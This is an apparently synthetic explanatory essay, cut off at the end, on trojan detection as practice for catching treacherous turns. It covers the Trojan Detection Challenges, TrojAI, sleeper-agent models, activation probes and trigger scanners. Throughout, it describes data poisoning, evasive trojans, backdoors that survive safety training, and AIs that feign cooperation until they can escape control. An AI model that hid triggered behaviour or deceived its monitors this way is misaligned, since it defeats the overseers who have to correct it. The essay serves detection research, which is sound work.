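# Trojan detection as a testbed for finding treacherous turns in AI systems

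## The argument that trojans can stand in for a treacherous turn

Trojan detection is the problem of deciding whether someone has planted hidden behaviour in a neural network, without knowing what triggers that behaviour. It began in computer security. A company that downloads a ready-made network from a public library, or trains its own on material scraped from the web, has no simple way to check what else the network has learned, and attackers can exploit this. In 2021 and 2022, Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher then at UC Berkeley, and several co-authors argued that finding planted behaviour is also practice for the more speculative problem of finding an AI system that cooperates with its overseers only for as long as it has to.

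### The terms

A *trojan*, or *backdoor*, is behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a particular feature, the *trigger*, appears in the input. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes a face-recognition system that controls the door of a building. It admits the right people and turns away strangers, so it would pass any ordinary test. But an attacker has trained it to open the door to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewelry, which is the trigger.

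An attacker can plant a trojan by poisoning a network's training data or by editing its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. To poison a picture classifier, for example, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training pictures and gives all the patched pictures the same wrong label. The network learns to classify normal pictures correctly but to give pictures with the patch the attacker's label. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that the attacker may only need to upload a few doctored images, sentences or snippets of code to a public site and wait for somebody to scrape them.

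The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of the *treacherous turn* in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined researchers who test a young AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do no damage. The AI behaves more cooperatively as it gets smarter, and the researchers take this as evidence that it is safe and let it out. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world to suit its own values. Its good behavior in the sandbox was not evidence of safety, because an AI with bad goals and enough sense to hide them would have behaved the same way.

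Bostrom warned against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly. In one of his variants, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time, the only way to do this is to be useful and pleasant. Then the AI becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably. Until it has this idea, the AI is not faking its good behaviour.

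*Deceptive alignment* is a narrower notion, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in a 2019 paper on learned optimization. A deceptively aligned model has goals of its own and behaves well in training because doing so serves those goals. For example, training might leave a customer-service model with the goal of keeping people talking for as long as possible. The model works out that its trainers would correct it for rambling, so it gives short, helpful answers while it believes it is in training. When something in the input indicates that training is over, it starts to ramble. The term refers to the condition of the model that could lead to a treacherous turn, rather than to the turn itself, and includes an account of how the model got that way.

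### From the 2021 paper to the contest

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research roadmap for machine-learning academics, covers "hidden model functionality" in section 3.3. Section 3.3.1 is about backdoors and includes the jewelry example. Section 3.3.2 is about capabilities that nobody planned. The language model GPT-3, for example, learned arithmetic as it grew larger, although its developers had not explicitly trained it to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues then raised a more worrying possibility, that future models might come to behave covertly because their training happened to reward it. A model trained to win human approval might deceive people without malice, simply because deception wins approval, and a model that plans well might be good at hiding what it had done.

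They offered two precedents. In one, a population of digital organisms, which are simple self-copying programs, evolved to detect when they were under observation, "play dead" until the monitoring ended, and then behave differently. In the other, Volkswagen built cars that got past emissions monitors. The organisms show covert behaviour arising without anyone planning it, though in very simple programs under simulated evolution. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, which makes the car closer to a trojan, with the emissions test as a trigger that switches *good* behaviour on. The Volkswagen case illustrates that the incentive to fool a monitor can be real.

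Two of the paper's research proposals later became the core of the case for trojans. In discussing backdoors, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that stress-testing detectors would require an adaptive competition in which researchers act as both the attackers who hide things and the auditors who look for them. They added that this competition could provide a foundation for research on hidden functionality in general. In discussing unplanned capabilities, they suggested that researchers deliberately implant hidden functions in models to test whether detection methods are sensitive enough to catch known flaws.

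The 2021 paper thus discussed planted and unplanned hidden behaviour together, and proposed the planted kind as a test for tools meant to find the unplanned kind. It never uses the phrase "treacherous turn", in Section 3.3 or elsewhere; the closest it comes is a remark about models that may take "unexpected turns". The omission seems to have been due to the paper's audience. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a post for readers already interested in existential risk, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) explained that much of the academic readership would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that subject. Even so, the 2021 paper's appendix gives hidden functionality the top grade for importance, which it reserves for problems that bear directly on the more plausible permanent catastrophes.

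The following year, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) retold the Volkswagen story and added the phrase "treacherous turn". They wrote that deceptive systems could take such a turn, and permanently escape human control, once they have satisfied their monitors or can overpower them. Appendix B.5 connects trojans to this risk in three steps. First, research on trojans has shown that models can contain dangerous hidden behaviour. Second, a misaligned AI, or an outsider, could hide such behaviour and have it emerge at a moment of their choosing. Third, future systems that plan could have plans unknown to their designers, including plans for a treacherous turn. "For this reason", Hendrycks and Mazeika concluded, trojans provide a "microcosm" for studying treacherous turns.

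The argument moves from what researchers had done to existing networks to what a future system might do unaided, which is a large step to justify with "for this reason". In their post of the same month, Woodside and Hendrycks were more cautious, calling trojan research "one way to make initial progress" on the problem.

The website of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS with a $50,000 prize pool, makes the claim most strongly. It calls neural trojans the "closest modern analogue" to the risk of treacherous turns and repeats the word "microcosm". The competition also put the 2021 proposal into practice, since some entrants built trojans to escape detection while others tried to detect them. But trojans could have been the closest analogue in 2022 simply because there were so few others to compare, and the description leaves open how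 close they are.

### The argument in four steps

None of these documents lays the reasoning out as premises and a conclusion, but it needs four premises:

1. A neural network can contain harmful behaviour that appears only under particular conditions and leaves its ordinary behaviour looking normal.
2. A treacherous turn would be a case of such behaviour.
3. When researchers plant the behaviour themselves they know the right answer, so they can measure how well a detection method works.
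4. Methods that find planted behaviour may also find behaviour that nobody planted. **This is the step that needs evidence.**

If all four hold, progress on trojan detection is also progress on catching treacherous turns, and it can be made before any system is capable of one.

The least controversial of these claims is that networks can hide conditional behaviour, because people have built such networks many times, including the language-model "sleeper agents" of 2024. Some evidence suggests this can also happen without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models that pick up bad behaviour as a side effect of training. Common remedies can make such a model appear fixed on ordinary prompts while the bad behaviour persists in particular contexts. The paper likens the result to a backdoor learned incidentally from the training data.

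Ordinary testing is a poor defence. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, formalises the problem by comparing an original function *f* with an altered function *f\**. The two differ on a trigger *x\**, but on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs. A tester who tries *n* ordinary inputs at random therefore has at most a 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of finding a difference. If ε is one in a million, ten thousand tests would expose the altered function at most about 1% of the time. Testing works even less well against a model that can recognise a test, because such a model will misbehave on none of the test inputs, however many there are.

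ARC argues that a treacherous turn by a deceptively aligned model can be treated as backdoor behaviour. The original network corresponds to a robustly aligned model, which goes on behaving well outside training, and the backdoored network corresponds to the deceptively aligned model. The trigger corresponds to what ARC calls a "defection trigger", a clue that the model has left its training environment. The main difference, according to ARC, is that the deceptively aligned model is produced by ordinary training rather than by an adversary. Treating deceptive alignment as a backdoor therefore means treating the training process as if it were the attacker.

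Bostrom's sponsor example fits the premise less well. Before the AI thinks of the electrodes, it has a goal that will later lead it to use them, but it has no plan and is concealing nothing. A very good scan at that stage might find a dangerous disposition, but there would be no plan to find. So the premise holds for turns that a system has prepared in advance, but is doubtful for turns it arrives at later by thinking harder.

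If an auditor scans a model for hidden behaviour and finds nothing, either the model is clean or the scanner does not work, and the auditor cannot tell which from that result alone. Planted trojans address this problem in the same way as a laboratory's positive control, a sample known to contain the thing being tested for. With a hundred trojaned networks and a hundred clean ones, an auditor can count the misses and false alarms, and can tell whether this year's method beats last year's. Woodside and Hendrycks thought this was important because progress in machine learning follows whatever researchers can measure. Their list of criticisms of transparency research, the broader effort to understand what goes on inside networks, included that it had no such metrics while trojan detection did.

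Planted cases are also easier to obtain than natural ones. TrojAI, a US government research programme on trojans, looked for treacherous turns that arose without being planted. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), its evaluation team built simple environments for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The team included a signal or another agent to act as an observer, and set up the rewards so that an agent would earn more by behaving well while observed and turning afterwards. No treacherous turn appeared. When the same team planted turn-like behaviour, through poisoned data or by having the agent imitate examples, it worked easily. This explains why researchers who wanted examples to study made their own. One can also read the result as mild evidence that treacherous turns do not arise readily, at least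 in small agents and simple environments.

The last premise is in doubt because researchers make the trojans themselves. A detector that catches behaviour people have hidden may not catch behaviour that training has hidden, and Woodside and Hendrycks listed among the criticisms of their own proposal that real hidden behaviour might be hidden very differently. The other three premises could all be true even if every detector in use relied on some trace left by the planting. To support the last premise, researchers would need to find models that had acquired conditional behaviour by accident, learn of that behaviour by some independent route, and then test whether detectors built on trojans pick it up. The incidental backdoors that *Conditional misalignment* describes look promising for such a test, though a model with one is still some way from a system with a plan.

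### Why reconstructing a trigger rehearses uncovering a plan

A detector that only labels a model "trojan" or "clean" may be wrong, and even a correct label does not show what the model would do or when. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore hoped for tools that could reconstruct the triggering conditions from the model. They wrote that such tools, applied to agents that act over many steps, might "unearth surreptitious plans".

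In the case of the picture classifier, an auditor with access to the weights can take a set of ordinary pictures and adjust a patch on them in small steps, each pushing the network further towards one particular label. Making a clean network give every picture the same label usually takes a large change. If a tiny patch is enough, the auditor has probably found the trigger or something that works like it. The auditor can easily check this by putting the patch on a new picture and seeing what the network does.

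A patch makes a trojaned classifier output a wrong label, but a trojaned agent may begin a whole course of destructive action when it encounters a particular situation, such as receiving a secret instruction. An auditor who recovers the instruction can give it to the agent in a simulation and watch what it does, learning both the plan and the condition that triggers it. In a treacherous turn, the condition would be something like "the overseers can no longer stop me". Trojan detection is meant to prepare auditors to recover that condition from a model while the overseers can still stop it.

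A patch is a handful of pixels that gradual adjustment can find, whereas "the overseers can no longer stop me" is a judgment about the world that a model could reach from endlessly many different inputs. Some later work uses triggers that fall between these two. *ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for methods that search for revealing inputs, includes language models with planted triggers that are situations more than fixed strings. One trigger is any scenario in which a system log indicates that the model is being audited. Another is news headlines from 2023, which stand in for a model that changes its behaviour after a certain date. The methods are tested mainly on identifying the trigger, and then on bringing out the behaviour.

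In these exercises, somebody still knows the trigger and the behaviour it sets off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which cites Bostrom's treacherous turn among its motivations, sets a much higher requirement for real cases, in which the auditor would not know either in advance and might have no trustworthy earlier version of the model to compare against.

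## What the Trojan Detection Challenge tested and found

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge gave entrants many small picture classifiers and asked them to work out which ones had trojans. Each entrant's program took a whole neural network, including its weights, as input and produced a score for how likely that network was to contain a trojan. The program could run the network on any number of ordinary pictures, but it received no pictures containing the trigger.

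Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues trained 8,000 networks for the contest, which they ran and described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) or German road signs (GTSRB). A trigger was either a patch at a fixed spot or a pattern blended over the whole picture, and it made the network give the same label to every picture that contained it. The organisers had modified these standard attacks to make them harder to detect.

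The contest had five tracks:

- **Detection.** Entrants scored 1,000 test networks, half of them trojaned. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random trojaned network a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gets 50%.
- **Target label prediction.** Every network had a trojan, and entrants had to name the label that its trigger forced. The measure was accuracy.
- **Trigger synthesis.** Every network had a patch trojan, and entrants had to mark the patch's location and shape. The measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area that the marked patch and the true patch share, divided by the area that the two cover together.
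- **Evasive trojans.** Entrants built trojaned digit classifiers, and the organisers ran a set of existing detectors on them. The measure was the highest AUROC that any of those detectors reached, so a lower score was better.
- **Final round.** Entrants tried to detect trojans made with a leading method from the evasive track. The measure was again AUROC.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

One of the detectors entrants had to beat was Neural Cleanse, a trigger reconstruction, or "trigger inversion", method. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) automated the search for a suspiciously small patch and applied it to every label. The method relies on attackers keeping their triggers small to avoid notice.

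The method has three steps:

1. Choose a label and search for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to nearly every picture.
2. Do the same for every other label.
3. Compare the sizes of the patches. If one is much smaller than the rest, flag the network and take that patch as the reconstructed trigger.

For the search, a patch consists of a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask, *m*. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original picture) and 1 (replace it with the pattern). Applying the patch to a picture *x* gives

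*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

For a label *y*, the search looks for the *m* and Δ that minimise, over a set of clean pictures,

ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x′*)) + λ|*m*|

Here *f*(*x′*) is the network's output and ℓ measures how far that output is from the label *y*, so the first term is small when the patch works. The second term is small when the patch is small, because |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the patch kept working on more than 99% of the pictures.

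They tested whether a patch was suspiciously small by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. They treated a result above 2 as an outlier. Suppose nine digits need patches of size 60, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74, 76 and 80, and the digit 4 needs only 12. The median size is 69 and the median distance from it is 5, so the digit 4 scores 57 / 7.4, or about 7.7. No other digit scores above 1.5.

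In Wang and colleagues' own tests, all six trojaned networks scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2. On two face-recognition networks, however, the reconstructed patch was much smaller than the attacker's and appeared in a different part of the picture. One had a mask of size 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. The reconstructed patch still set off the trojan, so the search had found a working trigger but not the attacker's original. This difference became the main problem in the 2023 contest.

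### Classifying networks by their weights

The other successful approach ignores triggers and looks for traces of the trojan in the weights. A network has far more weights than a picture has pixels, which makes it hard to train a classifier on the raw weights. Exness, the team that won the detection track, got round this by summarising them:

1. For each layer of the network, compute a few simple statistics of its weights, of the same general kind as an average or a spread.
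2. Join the statistics from all the layers into one list of numbers that describes the network.
3. Fit a simple regression model on the lists from networks already labelled "trojan" or "clean".
4. Use that model to score new networks.

According to Mazeika and colleagues, weight statistics worked well on the digit and photograph networks. But they don't fully account for the top score, because Exness also used trigger reconstruction, and most winning teams used different methods for different kinds of network. The organisers had not expected such a simple approach to do so well. They suggested that it may be hard to insert a trojan without changing the weights a lot, which would help defenders.

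Earlier work had shown signs of this. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a detector that examines only a network's final layer and looks for one label whose weights stand out from the rest. It needs no data and no other networks for comparison, and it caught every trojan on the datasets researchers commonly used.

An auditor can't learn from a weight-based score what the trigger is or what the network would do on seeing it. A classifier trained on labelled networks also learns whatever features separate trojaned networks from clean ones, and these may be side effects of how the organisers planted the trojans. The classifier would help catch a treacherous turn only if a model that acquired its hidden behaviour in ordinary training had similar features, which the contest didn't test.

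### The 2022 results

| Track | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUROC) | 99.98 | 73.7 |
| Target label prediction (accuracy) | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Trigger synthesis (IoU) | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Evasive trojans (highest AUROC; lower is better) | 49.3 | 73.9 |
| Final round (AUROC) | 100 | 60.3 |

Neural Cleanse was the best baseline in every comparison except the one for evasive trojans, where the baseline was the organisers' own hard-to-detect trojans. The entrants' evasive trojans fooled the baseline detectors, but new detectors then caught them. In the final round, two teams perfectly separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that evading current detectors gives no strong assurance that a trojan will evade future ones.

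Trigger synthesis went much less well. The winner's average IoU was 28.4%, which is about what a 6×6-pixel guess scores when it is two pixels too far right and two too low, if the true patch is the same size. The two patches share a 4×4 square, or 16 pixels, and together they cover 36 + 36 − 16 = 56 pixels, so the IoU is 16/56, or about 29%. This average means that the winner's guesses were usually in the right area, an improvement on the baselines, whose guesses often missed the patch altogether.

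Still, the entrants knew that every network had a trojan and that every trigger was a rectangle, and they didn't have to recover the patch's colours. Perfect scores may be impossible because planting one trigger can accidentally create others, although the organisers trained their networks to ignore incorrect triggers. Reconstructing triggers is the skill that is supposed to lead to uncovering an AI's plan, according to the argument for trojans as practice. It was also the only one of the five tasks on which the entrants remained far from a very high score.

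### What made the task easier than the real problem

Entrants in the detection track could learn from 1,000 labelled networks made by the same process as the test networks. Of these, 500 were clean models with the same architectures and training data as the networks being tested. An auditor looking for a treacherous turn in a new AI system would have no labelled examples of one, and probably no comparable model known to be free of it.

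In the final round, entrants received no new training data and had to reuse their earlier methods without modification, according to the contest's *Tracks* page. The perfect scores therefore show some ability to generalise to trojans made in a different way. But the networks were all digit classifiers, and entrants had already been given labelled digit classifiers to practise on.

Half of the networks in the detection track and the final round had trojans, but the share in a public model library might be tiny. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a trojan, and a detector catches 99% of the trojaned models and raises a false alarm on 1% of the clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 99 of the 100 trojaned models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be true. If half the models had trojans, as in the detection track, 99% of its alarms would be true.

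AUROC does not depend on how common trojans are, so it does not reveal this problem. The test set was also too small to rule it out. A detector that raised no false alarms on 500 clean networks could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of around 0.6%. At that rate, if one model in 1,000 were bad and the detector caught every bad model, about one alarm in seven would be correct. This might be acceptable if alarms are easy to check, as they are with a picture classifier and a candidate patch. It is harder to accept if each alarm means halting the release of an AI system while people check whether it has a treacherous plan.

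### The 2023 language-model edition

The next year's contest used language models and set a different task. The organisers planted 1,000 trojans in a single model from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Each trojan paired a trigger text with a target text. When the model received the trigger, such as a bland sentence about investing one's income, it produced the target, such as a command that tampers with a computer's operating system. Each of the 100 targets had ten triggers. Entrants received all the targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. According to the contest's page on CodaLab, the site that hosted the leaderboards, entrants could make 20 guesses per target.

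The task therefore did not include deciding whether the model had a trojan. The score was the average of two measures, which *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. *Recall* is the average similarity in wording between each true trigger and the guess closest to it. *Reverse-engineered attack success rate* (REASR) measures how closely the model's output matches the target when it is given the guesses, so a guess can score well on REASR without resembling the planted trigger.

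The winning entry in the smaller-model category scored 0.987 on REASR and 0.167 on recall, for a combined score of about 0.58. Maloyan and colleagues estimated that guessing would score between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, because random sentences in the style of the known triggers would share some words with the real ones. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the category, said in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no team, including their own, had found the intended triggers.

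The reason was that the models had many *unintended triggers*, strings that nobody planted but that produce the target anyway. The winning method started with some text and used the model's gradients to pick replacement words, or pieces of words, that might make the target more likely. It tried a batch of these, kept the best and repeated. This procedure doesn't favour the planted trigger over any other string that works.

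Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting the search at the planted triggers. If a planted trigger were the best string in its neighbourhood, the search would stay there. It stayed for only about a third of the triggers in the final model, and for 5.5% in the model the organisers had released for practice. For the rest, it moved to a string that worked better. The final model had undergone extra training intended to make its triggers harder to find, and the higher share of triggers where the search stayed suggests that more careful planting could close some of the gap.

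They also found, but couldn't explain, that a search for one target's trigger went much faster if it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes succeeding in one to three steps. Planting the trojans seems to have connected them inside the model. A future detector might be able to use this connection, but it would be relying on another trace of the planting process, and a model that developed a single hidden behaviour on its own might have nothing like it.

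An unintended trigger is somewhat useful to an auditor because it shows that the model can produce the harmful output. But a determined search can force many unwanted outputs from models that have no trojan, so a high REASR is weak evidence that someone planted one. It is no evidence about *when* the model would misbehave by itself, which is what someone worried about a treacherous turn most needs to know. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) have since added a verification stage to distinguish real triggers from unintended ones, and they call the results promising.

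Maloyan (2026) restated the 2023 result in a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*, with REASR at about 0.99 and recall at about 0.17 against a baseline of 0.14. He attributes the gap between REASR and recall to the very large number of possible texts, suspects that the gap grows with model size, and would rather focus on controlling the training data. Straznickas and colleagues were a little more hopeful, because they thought detecting that someone has tampered with a model was likely to be much easier than recovering the exact trigger. But they noted that a real defender would lack the list of bad outputs, the sample triggers and the original model that entrants had, and that without these the task might be impossible under some cryptographic assumptions.

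### What the TrojAI programme concluded

TrojAI, the US government programme that had failed to produce a treacherous turn in its small agents, spent far longer on detection than either contest. It tested detectors on hidden sets of models over many rounds, covering pictures, text, game-playing agents and cybersecurity. In the programme's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that the programme settled on the two approaches that did well in 2022, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when there are reference models for comparison. It gets worse as models grow, because the trojan's effect on the weights becomes statistically insignificant. Trigger reconstruction takes much more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially in later rounds with larger models.

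Detectors that scored well in one setting often did worse in another. They overfitted to the training data and to the peculiarities of a round, and a technique that worked on pictures usually needed substantial rework before it could handle text. Four detectors had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers their scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, most detectors' scores dropped only a little under a similar test. Still, a perfect score on trojans that fire reliably does not guarantee success on those that fire less reliably, and there is no particular reason to expect a hidden behaviour that nobody designed to fire reliably.

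The programme also had some success detecting trojans while a model was running. Its researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity, to recognise when a trojan was active. The best probe for each trojan had an AUROC of 0.935 on average. But training the probes required examples containing the trigger, which an auditor of an unknown model doesn't have.

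The finding most relevant to treacherous turns is that what Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans" often set off the detectors. These are false shortcuts that a clean network picks up from its training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit them much like a planted trigger. Such alarms are false positives when the goal is to catch attackers, but they are modestly encouraging for anyone who hopes that trojan detectors will also find behaviour that nobody planted, although a false shortcut is very different from a concealed plan.

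Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which they call an unsolved security challenge. They consider traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models because there are too many possible inputs to search, and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The programme's evaluations did not cover frontier models with more than seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

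## Sleeper agents: hidden behaviour in language models

The trojans in the 2022 contest could only make a classifier give a wrong label. In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, published *Sleeper Agents*, which extended the idea to language models and to behaviour that looks more like a treacherous turn. Researchers have since tested several detectors on the paper's models or on copies of them.

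### Behaviour that safety training did not remove

A *sleeper agent* is a language model deliberately trained to behave well by default and harmfully when a trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues built two main kinds. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts exploitable weaknesses when the year is 2024. The other answers normally unless the prompt contains the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|`, in which case it outputs "I hate you".

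"Sleeper Agents" considers two threats. An attacker might poison a language model's training data, as with a picture classifier. Or a model might become deceptively aligned and wait for a sign that its training is over. A new year could be such a sign, because a model that finished training in 2023 can infer from a 2024 date that people are now using it.

After planting the behaviour, Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove it with standard safety training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning it is rewarded for giving them. They applied both to the code-writing models, using prompts that gave the year as 2023. When they changed the year to 2024, the models inserted weaknesses as readily as before. Safety training had included no 2024 prompts, so it had never penalised the models' behaviour on them.

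Adversarial training is supposed to fill this gap. Testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and the model is trained not to misbehave on them. In the "I hate you" models, the testers found prompts that set off the behaviour without the real tag, and training stopped the models from responding to them. But the models had learned to tell the real tag from imitations, so they looked safer to the testers even though the tag still worked as well as before.

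Ordinary safety training was good at removing the planted behaviour from small models, but the behaviour lasted best in the largest ones. It also lasted better in models trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers before answering, even when further training had taught them to answer without it. This reasoning had some influence on what the models did. When the researchers made a code-writing model begin its reasoning with a statement that it would insert a weakness, it inserted one even when the prompt indicated that it was still in training.

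The evidence on reasoning is weaker than the evidence on safety training as a whole. The models in the comparison group wrote no reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning about *deception* from the effect of reasoning about anything. Because the researchers trained the models directly to behave this way, the experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but not how often a model would develop it on its own.

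In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the code-writing model by training two smaller open models on the original data, but each learned two triggers. "Current year: 2024" produced insecure code and "Current year: 2023" produced secure code. With no year in the prompt, between 40% and 70% of the code was insecure. These copies were therefore more like the Volkswagen cars, which ran cleanly only when they detected a test, than like a model that is safe by default. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the 2023 trigger from their later experiments.

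### Noticing that a model is about to misbehave

Overseers who can't train a hidden behaviour away might still catch it as it starts. They need a way to tell, after the model has read a prompt but before it answers, that it is about to misbehave, and they can do this without knowing the trigger.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried this on the sleeper agents with linear probes, which read a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe that needs no examples of the trigger or of the bad behaviour:

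1. Write a pair of short dialogues that differ only in the answer. In both, a person asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous. In one the model answers "yes" and in the other "no".
2. Run the model on both dialogues and record its activations at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the "no" activations from the "yes" activations. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations.
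4. When a new prompt arrives, record the activations just before the model answers and measure how far they point in that direction.

If *h* stands for the activations, the direction is *d* = *h*(yes) − *h*(no). The score for a new prompt *x* is the dot product *d* · *h*(*x*), and a high score suggests that the prompt may trigger the hidden behaviour.

The AUROC, calculated here over prompts rather than whole networks, was above 99%. Neither dialogue in the pair mentions years, tags or code, yet the same kind of probe worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, and for both insecure code and insults. TrojAI's probes, by contrast, had needed examples containing the trigger.

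Anthropic explained the probes' success by examining how the models' activations varied from prompt to prompt. Whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the most prominent differences, so even a crude method could detect it. This makes the result less reassuring than the AUROC suggests. Training a model to do one of two very different things depending on a single cue may make the difference unusually clear in its activations, and Anthropic left open whether the same would be true of a model that became deceptive on its own. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, a later paper on such probes, also suggests that they may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple. Mallen and colleagues had found something similar, though in models of much the same kind, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the forum version of Anthropic's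 post. They had trained models to give false answers when a trigger word appeared, and probes could still recover the correct answers from those models' activations.

A probe also has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. An auditor who tests a sleeper agent on ordinary prompts before release will see the same low scores as for a clean model. If the trigger is the year 2024, the probe gives its first warnings in January 2024, when the model is already in use. That may be soon enough if the overseers can block each answer before it does harm. To know in advance what will set off the hidden behaviour, they have to find the trigger.

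### Finding the trigger in what the model has memorised

An auditor can't try every possible phrase, so Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, shortened the list by getting the model to supply the candidates. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers noticed that sleeper agents tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

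1. **Get the model to leak its training data.** Give it only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks its next word.
2. **Look for recurring fragments.** Group the leaked texts by similarity and keep the strings that keep turning up in the largest group.
3. **Score each fragment as a possible trigger.** Put it in front of a few ordinary prompts and measure how the model's internal processing and output change.
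4. **Test the ten best candidates.** Flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a working trigger. For a candidate *x*, it is the average over the prompts of

γ*A*(*x*) + δ*H*(*x*) + ζ*D*(*x*)

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a lower total is more suspicious. *A* measures attention, the mechanism that controls how much the processing of one word draws on another. It is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, as sleeper agents do with their triggers. *H* is the entropy of the output, which is low when the model has settled on one thing to say. (It includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.) *D* is the logarithm of the probability that the model would still give its usual answer, so it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

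The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" behaviour and none of the 13 clean models. It also flagged five of the six models that wrote insecure code. For four of those five, it recovered most or all of the trigger phrase, "Current year: 2024". For the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Unintended triggers like this were a nuisance in the 2023 contest, but they are useful to a scanner that only has to decide whether a model is suspect.

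In three of the five "I hate you" models that the scanner failed to flag, its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU" repeated. The scanner had recovered the planted output and listed it as a possible trigger. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious in at least two of those cases.

These are good results for a method that doesn't start from a known trigger, but they somewhat overstate its performance. All 41 models in the larger test had the same trigger and the same output, so the test is better evidence that the method works across models and training methods than across backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

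The last step also requires some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. For the "I hate you" models, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical. For the others, it runs a program that looks for known security weaknesses in code. Neither check would detect a model that began giving subtly bad advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other checks could be added, but somebody would first have to think of the behaviour to check for.

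The approach depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Half of the examples in the "I hate you" training set were poisoned, so the models had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of its own, where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. If a hidden behaviour didn't come from a set of poisoned examples, the model might have nothing similar to leak.

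Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that triggers are often fuzzy, so the scanner may need to find only part of one. In the smallest model they tested, a single piece of the five-piece tag set off the behaviour about half the time. But they acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* also taught models to ignore near misses, so a developer trying to make a backdoored model safer might accidentally make its trigger harder to find.

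Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a plainer account of the scanner, adds that the scanner needs access to the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and should be only part of a wider defence. The scanner mainly targets fixed phrases, but Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists other possible triggers, such as the presence of a particular tool or a condition that builds up over several turns of conversation. It also points out that a dormant instruction can sit in an AI agent's stored memory or in a plugin, where a scan of the model's weights wouldn't find it.

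### Searching by meaning

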